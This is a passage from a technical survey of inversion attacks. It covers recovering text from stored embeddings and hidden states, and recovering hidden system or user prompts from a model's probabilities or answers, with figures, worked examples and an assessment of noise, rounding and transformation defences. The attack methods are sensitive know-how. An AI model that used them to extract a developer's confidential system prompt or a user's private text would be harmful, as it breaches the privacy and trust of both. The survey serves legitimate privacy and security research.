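The method also failed to activate 6.5% of the autoencoder features in any of 64 attempts. Texts that activate those features do exist, so the search missed them. Failures were especially common for features that depend on position, such as those for lists and tables.

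### Descriptions in words

Other methods train a language model to describe an activation. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the model receives the activation in place of a token in its prompt, followed by a question such as what the original text was about. It might answer "a negative film review". That could be correct and useful, but it is not an inversion, because the phrase does not produce the target activation when used as an input. Running it through the original model gives the phrase's own activation rather than the review's, so a mismatch would not show that the description is wrong. The method also doesn't require a match, so invented details can go undetected.

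Omissions from the description are no more reliable as evidence, because an activation can contain a concept that the describing model cannot put into words (*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, 2026).

In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) studied how to tell which of a describing model's answers to trust. They tested four describing models on finding a secret word that another model had learned in training but never output. Asking for a confidence rating didn't help. For free-text answers, the best guide was how often twenty sampled answers agreed. Agreement can still mislead if the describing model makes the same mistake every time.

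*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compares describing an activation directly with a two-step method that first inverts the activation to text and then interprets that text. If both methods answer a question equally well, the answer is not evidence that the direct description revealed anything beyond the original input.

A natural-language autoencoder jointly trains one network to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. According to *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), a method called Oracle Lens can also map its descriptions back to directions. If the reconstruction closely matches the original, the description contains enough information for the second network. But that network may fill gaps from its own prior, or the two networks may use words in ways that a human reader would misunderstand.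 Input sampling avoids these problems because it tests each text on the original model, whose weights stay fixed.

Descriptions can still be more informative about ideas that the original text never mentions. One prompt asks which state flag shows "the large mammal whose name rhymes with 'chair'". A sample from De Schamphelaere and colleagues' method contained the unstated answer, "bear". At least one of eight samples named the unstated intermediate idea for 50.0% of 92 such prompts, compared with 81.5% for the natural-language autoencoder. The autoencoder's outputs were about four times as long, which gave it more chances to include the right word.

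## Recovering text from embeddings and internal states with trained inverters

A company that searches its documents by meaning usually stores an embedding of each one, often with an outside provider that never receives the documents. An attacker who copies these embeddings wants to recover the original wording. This is hard because each embedding represents the whole text, so the attacker can't check a guess at the first word before guessing the rest.

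Early inverters wrote the text in a single attempt. One of them, GEIA, feeds the embedding to GPT-2 in place of the first token, as *ctELM* (2026) describes. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) tested a GPT-2 decoder of this kind on 32-token passages, and it got about half of the tokens right but never a whole passage. Their method, Vec2Text, corrects its guesses repeatedly.

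### Guess, embed and correct

Vec2Text requires access to the encoder but not to its weights. The attacker embeds several million texts and trains a language model, T5, to turn an embedding back into text. Given a stolen embedding e, this model writes a first guess x. The attacker embeds x to get φ(x), then gives a second model, the corrector, e, φ(x), the difference e − φ(x), and the tokens of x. The corrector writes a revised text, which the attacker embeds and feeds back in the same way. Once both models are trained, recovering a text requires no gradient descent.

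One of their examples is a sentence about the glass artist Nabo Gass, born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had him born on 11 August 1974 in Erlangen, and its embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the target. The second guess had the right year but the wrong day and town, and scored 0.99. The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth was exact. Correcting the errors left in the second guess therefore raised the similarity by only about 0.01.

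Morris and colleagues reported these rates of exact recovery, which were far above anything earlier inverters had achieved:

| Encoder and text length | No correction | 50 corrections | 50 corrections with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR, 32 tokens | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| OpenAI's ada-002, 32 tokens | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| OpenAI's ada-002, about 81 tokens | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

Beam search keeps several candidate texts after each correction instead of one. It matters more than extra corrections, since 20 corrections without it already recovered 40.2% of the GTR passages. Text length matters most, although the best guesses at the 81-token texts still had 84% token overlap with the originals.

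The corrections work because the attacker embeds every guess. In a separate test without beam search, 50 corrections recovered 52.0% of texts exactly, but only 4.2% when the corrector did not receive the embedding of its previous guess. The first guess hardly matters, since starting from random tokens gave 50.0% exact recovery after 20 corrections, compared with 51.6% from the usual first guess.

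A test on hospital notes helps show whether recovered text comes from the embedding or from the inverter's prior. Other researchers had replaced the patients' names with invented ones, so the inverter could not have learned which name belonged to which note. Morris and colleagues recovered 89% of the full names with correction and 11% without it. They recovered only 26% of the notes exactly.

### What replications found

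*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) reran the released GTR inverter and recovered 94.0% of 32-token passages exactly. This confirms the original evaluation but doesn't test whether training a new inverter gives the same result.

They also found that an inverter works best on texts of the length it was trained on. The released inverter for ada-002, trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, recovered only 4.8% of 32-token texts. The original 60.9% came from a separate 32-token inverter, which Morris and colleagues never released. The fall in accuracy with length therefore depends partly on the inverter's training, not just on the embedding.

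The 128-token inverter was not trained on passwords, and a prior over English helps little with them, but it still recovered 36% of easy passwords, such as "josue12", 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones. The GTR inverter recovered none.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained new inverters for two newer commercial encoders and for GTR. They tested texts of 60 to 80 characters, with at most five corrections and no beam search, and ignored differences in capitalisation:

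| Encoder | Numbers in the embedding | Exact recovery, health questions and instructions | Exact recovery, general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 1,536 | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| mistral-embed | 1,024 | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR | 768 | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The newer encoders are also vulnerable to inversion. These rates are not comparable with the earlier 92%, because the search was much shorter and the inverters had trained on passages of up to 128 tokens. Stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which an inverter can complete from its prior, may partly explain the high rates for health texts.

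### Few training pairs, or none

An attacker who can query the encoder can make training pairs cheaply. At 2023 prices, embedding five million short documents with OpenAI cost about $35. But a provider may limit queries, and training an inverter for each new encoder takes days. *ALGEN* (2025) avoids most of this work by reusing a decoder the attacker has already trained for a different encoder.

The attacker needs a matrix W that converts the target encoder's embeddings into those of their own encoder. They take some texts for which they can get both embeddings, and choose the W that minimises

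Σ ‖vᵢW − aᵢ‖²,

where vᵢ is the target encoder's embedding of text i and aᵢ is the attacker's own. If the rows of V and A hold these embeddings, ordinary least squares gives the answer directly:

W = (VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀA.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers and the attacker has three texts:

| Text | Target encoder | Attacker's encoder | Result of the conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0.1, 2) |
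| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1.1, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (1.3, 2) | (1.2, 2) |

The formula gives a matrix with rows (0.1, 2) and (1.1, 0). It can't fit all three texts exactly, because the third embedding is the sum of the other two in the target encoder but not in the attacker's. A stolen embedding (2, 1) becomes 2 × (0.1, 2) + 1 × (1.1, 0) = (1.3, 4), which the attacker's decoder turns into text.

With real embeddings, a small number of pairs leaves much of W undetermined. If the target embedding has 1,536 numbers and the attacker has 100 pairs, infinitely many matrices fit the pairs perfectly. The pseudo-inverse gives the smallest of these matrices, which discards any part of a stolen embedding perpendicular to all 100 known ones. The remaining part probably contains more information about the text's subject than about its exact words.

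*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, which needs no leaked pairs but needs access to the target encoder. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker embeds some of them with both their own encoder and the target's. The attacker then fits a linear map from their own embedding space to the target's and uses it to score further sentences without querying the target encoder each time. The fit uses ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalizes large matrix entries and gives a single answer even with few pairs. The map improves as queries add pairs.

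In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) also search for a text whose embedding matches the target, without training an inverter for the encoder. They claim to recover "key semantic information", which is less than the exact wording.

The vec2vec method needs neither paired data nor access to the target encoder. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) trains it on separate collections of embeddings from two encoders, without information about which embeddings belong together. In one test, its translations into GTR's embedding space had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 with the true GTR embeddings, and the true embedding was the closest match 99% of the time. Without translation, the true embedding ranked about 4,169th on average, so the test must have involved roughly 8,000 texts.

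Picking the right text out of thousands of mostly unrelated ones is easier than telling apart two sentences that differ only in a date. The matching figures show that a translated embedding can be used to identify its text within a known collection, which may be enough to infer a topic or an attribute such as a diagnosis. They don't show that a decoder could recover the wording. The strong evidence for recovering wording is still Vec2Text, which was trained on millions of pairs.

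Fluent output isn't evidence of success either. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) gave a language model encrypted or random vectors to decode, and the model wrote grammatical text unrelated to any original. An attacker with access to the target encoder can detect such invented text by embedding it and comparing the result with the original vector. vec2vec was designed for attackers without that access, who can't run this check.

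### One vector per text or one per token

Many encoders compute a hidden state for every token and average the states into one embedding, which can lose information. In the toy model used earlier for token search, the text "b c a" has the states 2, 5 and 3.5, while "b b c" has the states 2, 3 and 5.5. Both sets average 3.5, so the embedding cannot distinguish the texts, even though their states differ from the second position onward.

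Exact coincidences are much less likely with hundreds of numbers, and Morris and colleagues found no sign that collisions hindered Vec2Text. Still, the embedding has fewer numbers per token as a text gets longer:

| Vector or vectors | Length of text | Numbers per token |
|---|---|---|
| GTR embedding | 32 tokens | 24 |
| ada-002 embedding | 32 tokens | 48 |
| ada-002 embedding | 81 tokens | 19 |
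| Hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, one layer | any | 4,096 |

In principle, even 24 numbers are more than enough to store a token. At 16 bits each they hold 384 bits, and identifying one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16. An embedding that averages over 81 tokens is hard to invert in practice because changing one token moves it only slightly, and the attacker has to find all 81 before an exact match confirms any of them. An attacker who has the model's weights and a state for every token can confirm the tokens one at a time.

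Recovery depends on more than the number of embedding values per token. At 32 tokens, ada-002 has twice as many as GTR, yet Vec2Text recovered fewer texts from its embeddings. In Elaasar and Lopes' tests, longer embeddings went with higher recovery, but the tests covered only three encoders, which also differ in training and design, so they don't establish that length was the cause.

### Inverting hidden states without the weights

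In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) trained an inverter for hidden states. The attacker they considered is an outside auditor who monitors a model's hidden states for signs of errors or misuse but doesn't have its weights. The auditor runs their own prompts through the model, records the states at one layer, and trains T5 to translate the states back into prompts. An added layer converts each state to the size that T5 accepts.

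They tested this on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, after training on short instructions:

| Test prompts | Average length | Exact recovery | Token overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the training dataset's test split | 26 tokens | 61.4% | 96.9% |
| General instructions (NoRobots) | 89 tokens | 13.0% | 65.8% |
| Synthetic system prompts | 177 tokens | 0% | 72.9% |

The number of values per token is the same in every row, so it can't explain the decline. Longer texts have more chances for an error, and the lower two rows also come from different datasets. Exact token search recovers nearly every short text from the same model, which suggests that the inverter causes most of the errors.

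For longer prompts, Dong and colleagues trained the inverter on about 9,500 general instructions. Token overlap reached 81.6% on prompts of about 1,000 tokens, but the inverter produced nothing meaningful for coding prompts, which differed too much from its training data. On long prompts, it typically left out whole sentences, especially from the middle or end. A reader might not notice the omissions because the remaining text is fluent.

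Their other main attack uses the weights. It adjusts the input vectors by gradient descent until they produce the observed states, then picks the nearest tokens. One version adjusts each vector directly. The other builds each vector from a fixed set of directions and limits its size, which keeps the gradients manageable in deep layers. These are the rates of exact recovery on 479 short texts with Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers:

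| Layer | Direct adjustment | Combination of fixed directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.6% | not reported |
| 8 | 6.1% | 48.2% |
| 16 | not reported | 31.7% |
| 24 | not reported | 27.4% |
| 32 | not reported | 4.0% |

Dong and colleagues suggest that fewer texts are recovered from deep layers because those layers contain fewer features of the input text. But one version of the search recovered eight times as many texts as the other from the same hidden states at layer 8, so much of the fall with depth could also come from the difficulty of the search. The results from the trained inverter don't settle this, because it was tested only at the middle layer.

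The weight-based attack is stronger on very long prompts when the attacker has the exact model. It reached 86.9% token overlap on one medical prompt of 4,112 tokens. But it works poorly when the attacker has only a slightly different model. When the attacker used a copy of Llama-3 tuned to imitate Llama-3.1, token overlap on counselling prompts was at most 31%. An inverter trained on Llama-3.1 and applied to Llama-3 without adjustment reached 79%.

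Trained inverters can also work on models where token search cannot, such as BERT. According to *ctELM*, an earlier reproduction of Vec2Text recovered text from BERT's per-token states.

### Noise, rounding and secret transformations

The simplest protection for a stored embedding is to add random noise. Morris and colleagues replaced φ(x) with φ(x) + λε, where the entries of ε are independent random numbers with a variance of 1. They measured how well a search system still ranked documents, and how much of the wording Vec2Text recovered on BLEU, a 0-to-100 score for matching word sequences:

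| λ | Retrieval score | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

At λ = 0.01, the noise lowers retrieval quality by 2% and appears to remove most of the wording. Ten times as much noise makes the search useless. Seputis and colleagues found the same pattern and warn that the amount of noise needs careful tuning. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) likewise notes that retrieval keeps working only if the noise is minimal.

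However, the inverter in these tests had trained only on clean embeddings, and the noise hides less than the score suggests. If a GTR embedding has length 1, noise at λ = 0.01 adds a vector of length about 0.28. This vector points in a random direction, so its typical component along the line between the embeddings of two particular texts is only 0.01. If a wrong text's embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the right one, the two are 0.14 apart. The noise would have to move the right embedding more than 0.07 toward the wrong one, or seven standard deviations, to make the wrong text the closer match. An attacker comparing these two texts would almost never choose wrongly, but might confuse texts that differ only by a comma.

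The information therefore remains largely available to an attacker who can find good candidates or learn to ignore the noise. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes such an attack, which trains one network to clean noisy embeddings and a second to turn the cleaned embeddings into text, then tunes both together. Finally, it trains a corrector that compares the cleaned target with the cleaned embedding of each guess. A defender should test noise against this kind of attacker, which Morris and colleagues acknowledge they did not do.

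Seputis and colleagues also tried rounding each number in the embedding to 8 bits. On five datasets, retrieval scores changed by at most 2%, while BLEU fell from 36–63 to 16–27. This drop is surprisingly large, because noise at λ = 0.001 lowered Vec2Text's score by only a tenth. For an embedding of length 1, the typical rounding error is smaller than that noise unless one entry exceeds 0.44, so something else in the setup may have contributed. They did not test an inverter trained on rounded embeddings, but say one might recover some of the lost detail.

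Another approach transforms embeddings in a way the attacker doesn't know. *Transform Before You Query* (2025) uses a learned map between the spaces of two encoders. This reduced Vec2Text's BLEU from 52.5 to less than 3, while retrieval accuracy fell by about 1%. If Vec2Text wasn't retrained on the transformed embeddings, its low score mainly reflects the unfamiliar input. An attacker with some matching pairs of original and transformed embeddings could try to undo the transformation by least squares, as ALGEN does for a new encoder.

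*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* lists a secret scaling factor among earlier defences. This defence is even weaker when an encoder's embeddings all have length 1, because dividing a scaled embedding by its length undoes the scaling. For example, if the secret factor turns (0.6, 0.8) into (3, 4), dividing by the new length of 5 restores the original.

### Protecting hidden states

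Dong and colleagues tested protections for the middle layer of Llama-3-8B by trying to recover counselling prompts with their trained inverter. They also measured how each protection affected the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Rounding the model's weights to 4 bits lowered the score from 65% to 62% but left token overlap between the recovered and original prompts at 89%. Moderate noise in the input vectors lowered the score below 40% and barely affected the inversion. Stronger noise stopped the inverter but also reduced the score to the level of guessing.

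Randomly setting at least 70% of the hidden values to zero also reduced the model's performance to chance, while the recovered prompts still scored above 70 for similarity in meaning. In their attacks on related models, however, token overlap was only 31% to 43% at similarity scores of 68 to 72. The prompts recovered despite this defence therefore probably kept the subject but lost most of the wording.

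Keeping fewer vectors may offer more protection. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) pools each block of four tokens into one vector and adds noise. It reports that zero-shot inversion recovered no meaningful wording. This is a weak test because the attack is designed to recover meaning rather than wording, and it wasn't trained on pooled, noisy vectors. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of pooling from that of noise.

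Noise is harder to use on hidden states than on embeddings because the model's later layers have to compute with the hidden states. A search system needs only a rough ranking, but a language model may need a particular name or number from the prompt. A trained inverter can often recover the same information that the later layers can use. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend protecting the whole model, for example by running it on processors that hide its memory from the server's operator.

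## Recovering prompts from a language model's probabilities and answers

People who use a chatbot through an app see its answers but not its hidden states. Some services also report the probability the model assigned to each token. The app often puts a system prompt, a block of hidden instructions, before whatever the user types, and its developer may regard those instructions as a trade secret. A user's prompt can be hidden too, for example when someone publishes only the answer. Researchers have tried to recover such prompts from all the probabilities for one token, from the probabilities for many tokens in a row, and from the answer alone.

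### One set of next-token probabilities

Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, were the first to train an inverter on a language model's next-token probabilities. They first checked how long a single word continues to affect those probabilities. In 100 Wikipedia texts, they replaced one word with a synonym and compared the model's predictions at later positions. The probabilities of the likely tokens soon became nearly the same for both versions, but the full sets of probabilities, stored at 16-bit precision, still differed. This shows that the output distinguishes the two texts, but not that anyone could work out which word changed.

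Morris and colleagues use T5 as their inverter. T5 takes a sequence of word vectors as input, but the target model, Llama 2 7B, produces a single list of 32,000 probabilities. To convert the list, they take the logarithm of each probability, cut the list into 42 pieces of up to 768 numbers, and pass each piece through its own small network. T5 then processes the results as if they were the vectors of 42 words. Morris and colleagues trained the inverter on about 2.3 million instructions, cut to at most 64 tokens each, and tested it on other instructions from the same collection.

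The inverter recovered 26.6% of the test prompts exactly, with a token overlap of 77.8%. For Llama 2 Chat, the version trained to hold conversations, the figures were 23.4% and 75.8%. Exact recovery fell to 6–11% on programming tasks and on a set of requests to a chat assistant, which did not resemble the training data.

The errors show where the inverter relies on its prior. One prompt asked whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in 1937, the year *Of Mice and Men* came out. The inverter returned a question of the same form about J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. It correctly dated Salinger's book to 1951, a date T5 must have learned from its own training text.

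Morris and colleagues also hid some of the probabilities by replacing them with an average value, keeping only the largest, only the smallest or a random selection. In every case, the inverter did poorly until it received almost the whole list. They take this as a sign that the very unlikely tokens carry a lot of information about the prompt. However, an inverter trained on complete lists could also fail because a list full of identical values is unlike its training data. The structure of the output layer favours this second explanation.

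### Why most of the probabilities are redundant

A language model's logits are Wh, where h is the final hidden state, a vector of D numbers, and W is the last weight matrix, which has one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. The logits therefore depend on only D numbers, however large V is. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* to compress the probabilities without losing information.

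Turning logits into probabilities subtracts the same amount from every logit on the logarithmic scale. That amount cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another, which leaves

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·h,

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the rows of W for tokens i and j. Each such difference is therefore a linear function of the hidden state.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden width of two, and the hidden state is (1, 2). The last column compares each token with token e:

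| Token | Row of W | Logit | Probability | log p − log pₑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.086 | 2 |
| b | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.234 | 3 |
| c | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.636 | 4 |
| d | (2, −1) | 0 | 0.032 | 1 |
| e | (1, −1) | −1 | 0.012 | 0 |

Subtracting the row for e from the row for a gives (0, 1), so the difference for a is always the second number in the hidden state. For d, the subtraction gives (1, 0), so its difference is always the first number. Keeping only these two differences, 2 and 1, out of the five numbers loses no information, because the others can be calculated from them. The difference for c is always twice that for a, and the difference for b is always twice that for a minus that for d.

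The choice of tokens matters. Keeping only a and c would give 2 and 4, which both depend only on the second number in the hidden state, so the first number would be lost. Nazir and colleagues found that some tokens in real models have almost linearly dependent rows, so they keep D + 100 randomly chosen tokens, which gave better results than keeping the first D. Their compression doesn't require knowing W. Without W, the attacker gets the hidden state multiplied by an unknown matrix, but the matrix is the same for every prompt, so an inverter can learn to work with it.

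Llama 2 7B has a hidden width of 4,096, so 4,097 suitably chosen next-token probabilities determine the other 27,903, apart from rounding errors. A random half of the list almost certainly includes such a set, and so contains the same information as all 32,000. Morris and colleagues' inverter still did badly with half the list. Their test therefore shows what one inverter could do with incomplete lists. It doesn't establish how many probabilities a service can safely reveal.

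### Probabilities over many steps

In PILS, a method by Nazir and colleagues, compression makes it practical to use the probabilities from many steps of an answer. The target model generates an answer by always choosing the most likely token, and PILS compresses the probabilities at each step into one vector. T5 then predicts the prompt from the sequence of vectors. Storing 16 steps for two million training prompts took more than 500 gigabytes, and would have taken about eight times as much without compression.

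With a single step, PILS performed about as well as Morris and colleagues' method, as it should if the compression loses nothing. More steps helped a great deal. These are the rates of exact recovery for Llama 2 Chat:

| Steps in training | Steps in the test | Instructions like the training data | Programming tasks | Requests to an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
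| 16 | 16 | 40.5% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| 16 | 32 | 45.4% | 56.7% | 9.9% |
| 32 | 32 | 47.0% | 59.6% | 11.9% |
| 32 | 64 | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

The best earlier methods reached 23.4%, 16.9% and 6.6% on the three datasets. On programming tasks, an inverter trained on 16 steps recovered more than twice as many prompts exactly when it was given 32 steps, without further training. Nazir and colleagues suggest that T5 can handle the extra steps because it had already learned to process longer sequences.

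Much of the benefit probably comes from repetition. Chat models often begin by restating the request, so a word from the end of the prompt may not noticeably affect the output until the answer reaches that part of the request. In one example, the inverter recovered "afraid" only after the answer had included "fear". Repetition doesn't explain every case, since the inverter recovered "felt" from the same prompt when the answer had reached the unrelated word "have".

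Results that use probabilities from several steps are harder to interpret. The most likely token at each step is also the next token of the answer, so the probabilities reveal the answer's text. If the answer repeats the prompt, an inverter could recover the prompt from that text and would hardly need the other probabilities. Single-step results are better evidence of what the probabilities alone contain, because there is no answer yet that could repeat the prompt.

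Repetition matters even more for the original Llama 2, which hasn't been trained for conversation and tends to continue a text by copying it. Asking this model to reveal its prompt, with the most successful of about twenty wordings, recovered 61.5% of the programming tasks and 64.5% of the requests exactly, compared with 48.1% and 35.4% for PILS. None of those wordings recovered any prompt exactly from Llama 2 Chat, so an inverter is most useful against models that have learned not to repeat their prompts.

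System prompts were much harder to recover. Nazir and colleagues tested an inverter trained on ordinary instructions on two collections of system prompts given to Llama 2 Chat. Token overlap was 38.3% for prompts that assign the model a role and 34.1% for prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, a marketplace for customised versions of ChatGPT. The researchers think the main reason is that chat models learn not to reveal system prompts. But training the inverter on 50 examples from each collection raised the overlap to 50.7% and 43.7%, so at least part of the difficulty was that it had not been trained on this kind of text.

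PILS also adapts poorly to models it was not trained on. A new model may have a different vocabulary, so Nazir and colleagues use least squares on the tokens both models share to find the hidden state of the original model that best fits the new model's logits. When they moved an inverter from Llama 2 to Mistral 7B, its output on ordinary instructions had a 37.7% token overlap with the true prompts, versus 61.0% for a text-only inverter. Probabilities contain more information than text, but much of what the inverter learns about them applies only to the model it was trained on.

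Nikolaou and colleagues note that such inverters usually give approximate results and cannot guarantee an exact one. An attacker with access to the probabilities could check a guess by running it through the same model and comparing the probabilities, though neither inverter includes this check. As an earlier section explained, two different prompts almost never give exactly the same probabilities in an idealised model, so a close match would be strong evidence that the guess is right.

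### What a written answer leaves out

The check is much weaker when only the text is visible. In the five-token model, two prompts with hidden states (1, 2) and (2, 2) give token c probabilities of about 64% and 70%. A program that always chooses the most likely token writes c for both. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example, in which the prompts "3-1" and "1+1" both lead to "2". No method can tell from "2" which prompt someone typed.

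More generally, if x is a prompt and y an answer, Bayes' rule gives

P(x | y) ∝ P(x) × P(y | x).

P(x) is the prior probability of the prompt x, and P(y | x) is the probability that the model answers it with y. If two prompts are equally likely to produce the answer, an inverter has only the prior to distinguish them, so it will choose the more common prompt even if the rarer one is the original.

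Several randomly sampled answers to the same question can distinguish prompts that one answer cannot. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the model says "yes" to the first 80% of the time and to the second 50% of the time. After one "yes", the probability of the first prompt is 62%. After ten answers, eight of them "yes", it is 87%. Repeating the question is pointless if the service always chooses the most likely token, because the answer should be the same every time. An attacker can still ask many different questions and combine the answers. For system prompts, Morris and colleagues are therefore too optimistic in concluding that the only foolproof protection is to always choose the most likely token and hide the most likely tokens' probabilities.

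### Sixty-four answers to one prompt

Morris and colleagues also trained an inverter on a single written answer per prompt. For Llama 2 Chat, its reconstructions had a token overlap of 65.1% with the original prompts, but none matched exactly. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) introduced output2prompt, which gives a T5 model 64 answers per prompt instead of one. It processes each answer separately and then joins the resulting vectors, which takes far less memory than comparing every token in every answer with every other. Training took four hours on one GPU.

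They trained it on 30,000 prompts from the collection Morris and colleagues had used, generating the 64 answers with high randomness so that they would differ. On 1,000 test prompts, it recovered 21.1% exactly for Llama 2 Chat and 41.0% for the original Llama 2. Using 256 answers instead of 64 barely improved the results. On two other collections of prompts, it recovered almost none exactly.

To recover system prompts, Zhang and colleagues used four ordinary requests, such as asking the chatbot for 16 sentences describing itself, which produce 64 short outputs in all. A service can't easily block such requests, because normal users make them too. They trained their inverter, output2prompt, on synthetic prompts that GPT-3.5 had written from the names and descriptions of real GPT Store apps. It scored 36.8 out of 100 on BLEU on other synthetic prompts, but only 6.4 on real GPT Store prompts.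 GPT-3.5 wrote all the synthetic prompts following the same instructions, so the inverter could learn its style, which probably explains much of the higher score.

Zhang and colleagues prefer to measure success by the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and recovered prompts. They argue that somebody who wants to copy an app needs only a prompt that works like the original. The similarity was 98.1 out of 100 for synthetic prompts and 89.9 for real ones, but this measure barely responds to missing text. When the original prompts averaged 433 tokens, the recovered ones averaged 204, so they must have left out or condensed a great deal, and the similarity was still 97.4. Nazir and colleagues stopped reporting it because nearly every method scores so high.

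An attacker cannot recover some instructions from ordinary answers. Zhang and colleagues describe a system prompt that makes a chatbot act as a historian until the user types "CHANGE", and then as an expert on future technology. Unless the attacker types that word, the second half of the prompt never affects an answer.

### Letting the model decode its own answers

Ye and colleagues recover prompts from the answer text, but they also need the target model's weights. They reason that a model that can turn prompts into answers already contains much of what is needed to do the reverse. But feeding an answer straight back into the model does not work. When they tried this with GPT-2, the recovered prompts scored only 4.75 on BLEU.

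The Inv²A method therefore adds a trained encoder. The encoder turns the answer into a sequence of vectors that replace the usual token vectors at the target model's input. The target model, whose weights stay fixed, then writes the prompt. The encoder first learns to produce similar vectors for different answers to the same prompt, and then to produce vectors from which the target model writes the correct prompt.

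Tests of Inv²A on Llama 2 Chat used eight collections of instructions, with 15,000 training prompts and 500 test prompts from each. Given one answer per prompt, Inv²A had an average BLEU score of 41.8 and recovered 10.4% of prompts exactly, compared with 35.3 and 4.0% for output2prompt. Given eight answers to each of 500 synthetic system prompts, Inv²A scored 24.3, compared with 21.3 for output2prompt, and recovered two prompts exactly.

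The method works, but there is weaker evidence for the idea behind it, that a model is especially good at decoding its own answers. If that were true, decoding with a different model should make the results much worse. When Ye and colleagues used Qwen2 as the decoder instead, the BLEU score fell only from 35.2 to 33.4, and exact recovery hardly changed. Most of the advantage over output2prompt may come from using a much larger language model than T5 to write the prompt.

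Ye and colleagues describe two situations in which an attacker would have the weights. Several computers may share the work of running an open model, so that the last one has the answer but not the prompt. A company may also publish a model's weights and run the model as a web service with a hidden system prompt.

### Continuing an answer backwards

In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict each token from the ones after it, so that it can start from an answer and generate the prompt backwards. The model needs only one answer per prompt, and it can learn from text that the target model generates.

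To produce that text, they start the target model from each token in its vocabulary and have it generate up to 256 tokens. For Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, this gives about 38 million tokens per round of training. They reverse the order of the tokens in each text and train a new model on the reversed texts in the usual way. When reversed, a text that ends "how does it affect the body?" begins "? body the affect it does how", so predicting the next token in the reversed text means predicting the previous one in the original. Finally, they tune the model on 400 real prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by users, together with the target model's answers.

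On 100 other ShareGPT prompts, the method scored 63.1 on BLEU for the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 40.6 for the best version of output2prompt. But output2prompt scored slightly higher on cosine similarity (89.4 against 86.1) and on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words two texts share.

Suhail and colleagues also report an "exact match" of 64.8, which cannot be the percentage of prompts recovered without error. Every such prompt would have a token overlap of 100%, so the average overlap would be at least 64.8%, but they report 63.6%. For output2prompt, the reported overlap of 21.0% is far below the ROUGE-L score of 69.9. Both discrepancies could be explained if they compared the texts position by position, because one extra word near the beginning would make nearly everything after it count as wrong. The title's claim of "near-exact" reconstruction therefore rests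 mainly on the BLEU score and on examples.

The backward model can also produce several prompts for the same answer. Suhail and colleagues gave it an answer about competitors' pricing strategies and sampled seven prompts. One was identical to the original, "How to reach out to competitors to find their pricing strategies?", and another asked which tactics a company could use to find them. A user who saw only the answer would have no reliable way to identify the original. Running each prompt through the target model would rule out those that produce a different answer, but it could not distinguish between prompts that produce nearly the same answer.

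### Searching for a prompt by asking again

In *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, Li and Klabjan (2024) use evolutionary search without training anything. A language model proposes and revises the candidate prompts. The search starts by giving GPT-3.5 five answers to the hidden prompt and asking for five prompts that could have produced them. The program then runs each suggestion through the target model and measures how many words the new answer shares with each original answer.

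A candidate prompt's score is halfway between its answer's average and highest overlap with the five original answers. For example, if the overlaps are 30%, 30%, 40%, 40% and 60%, the average is 40% and the score is 50%. The highest overlap counts separately because a correct prompt may produce an answer close to only one of the originals. GPT-3.5 then describes how each new answer differs from the originals and revises the prompt accordingly. The search keeps the best candidates and repeats these steps five times.

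Starting with five answers prevents the common mistake of putting details from a single answer into the recovered prompt. GPT-3.5 made this mistake with "customer service" and "data analytics" when it was given only one answer to a request for start-up ideas. With five answers, it could identify these details as specific to one answer.

Li and Klabjan tested the method on 20 prompts from each of five collections. For GPT-3.5's answers, the recovered prompts had an average cosine similarity to the originals of 90.1 when measured with one OpenAI encoder and 71.2 with another, so a similarity score means little without the name of the encoder. They report that the method's cosine similarity for GPT-3.5 was on average 10.9% higher than output2prompt's across their test sets, although that version of output2prompt was trained on answers from Llama 2 Chat.

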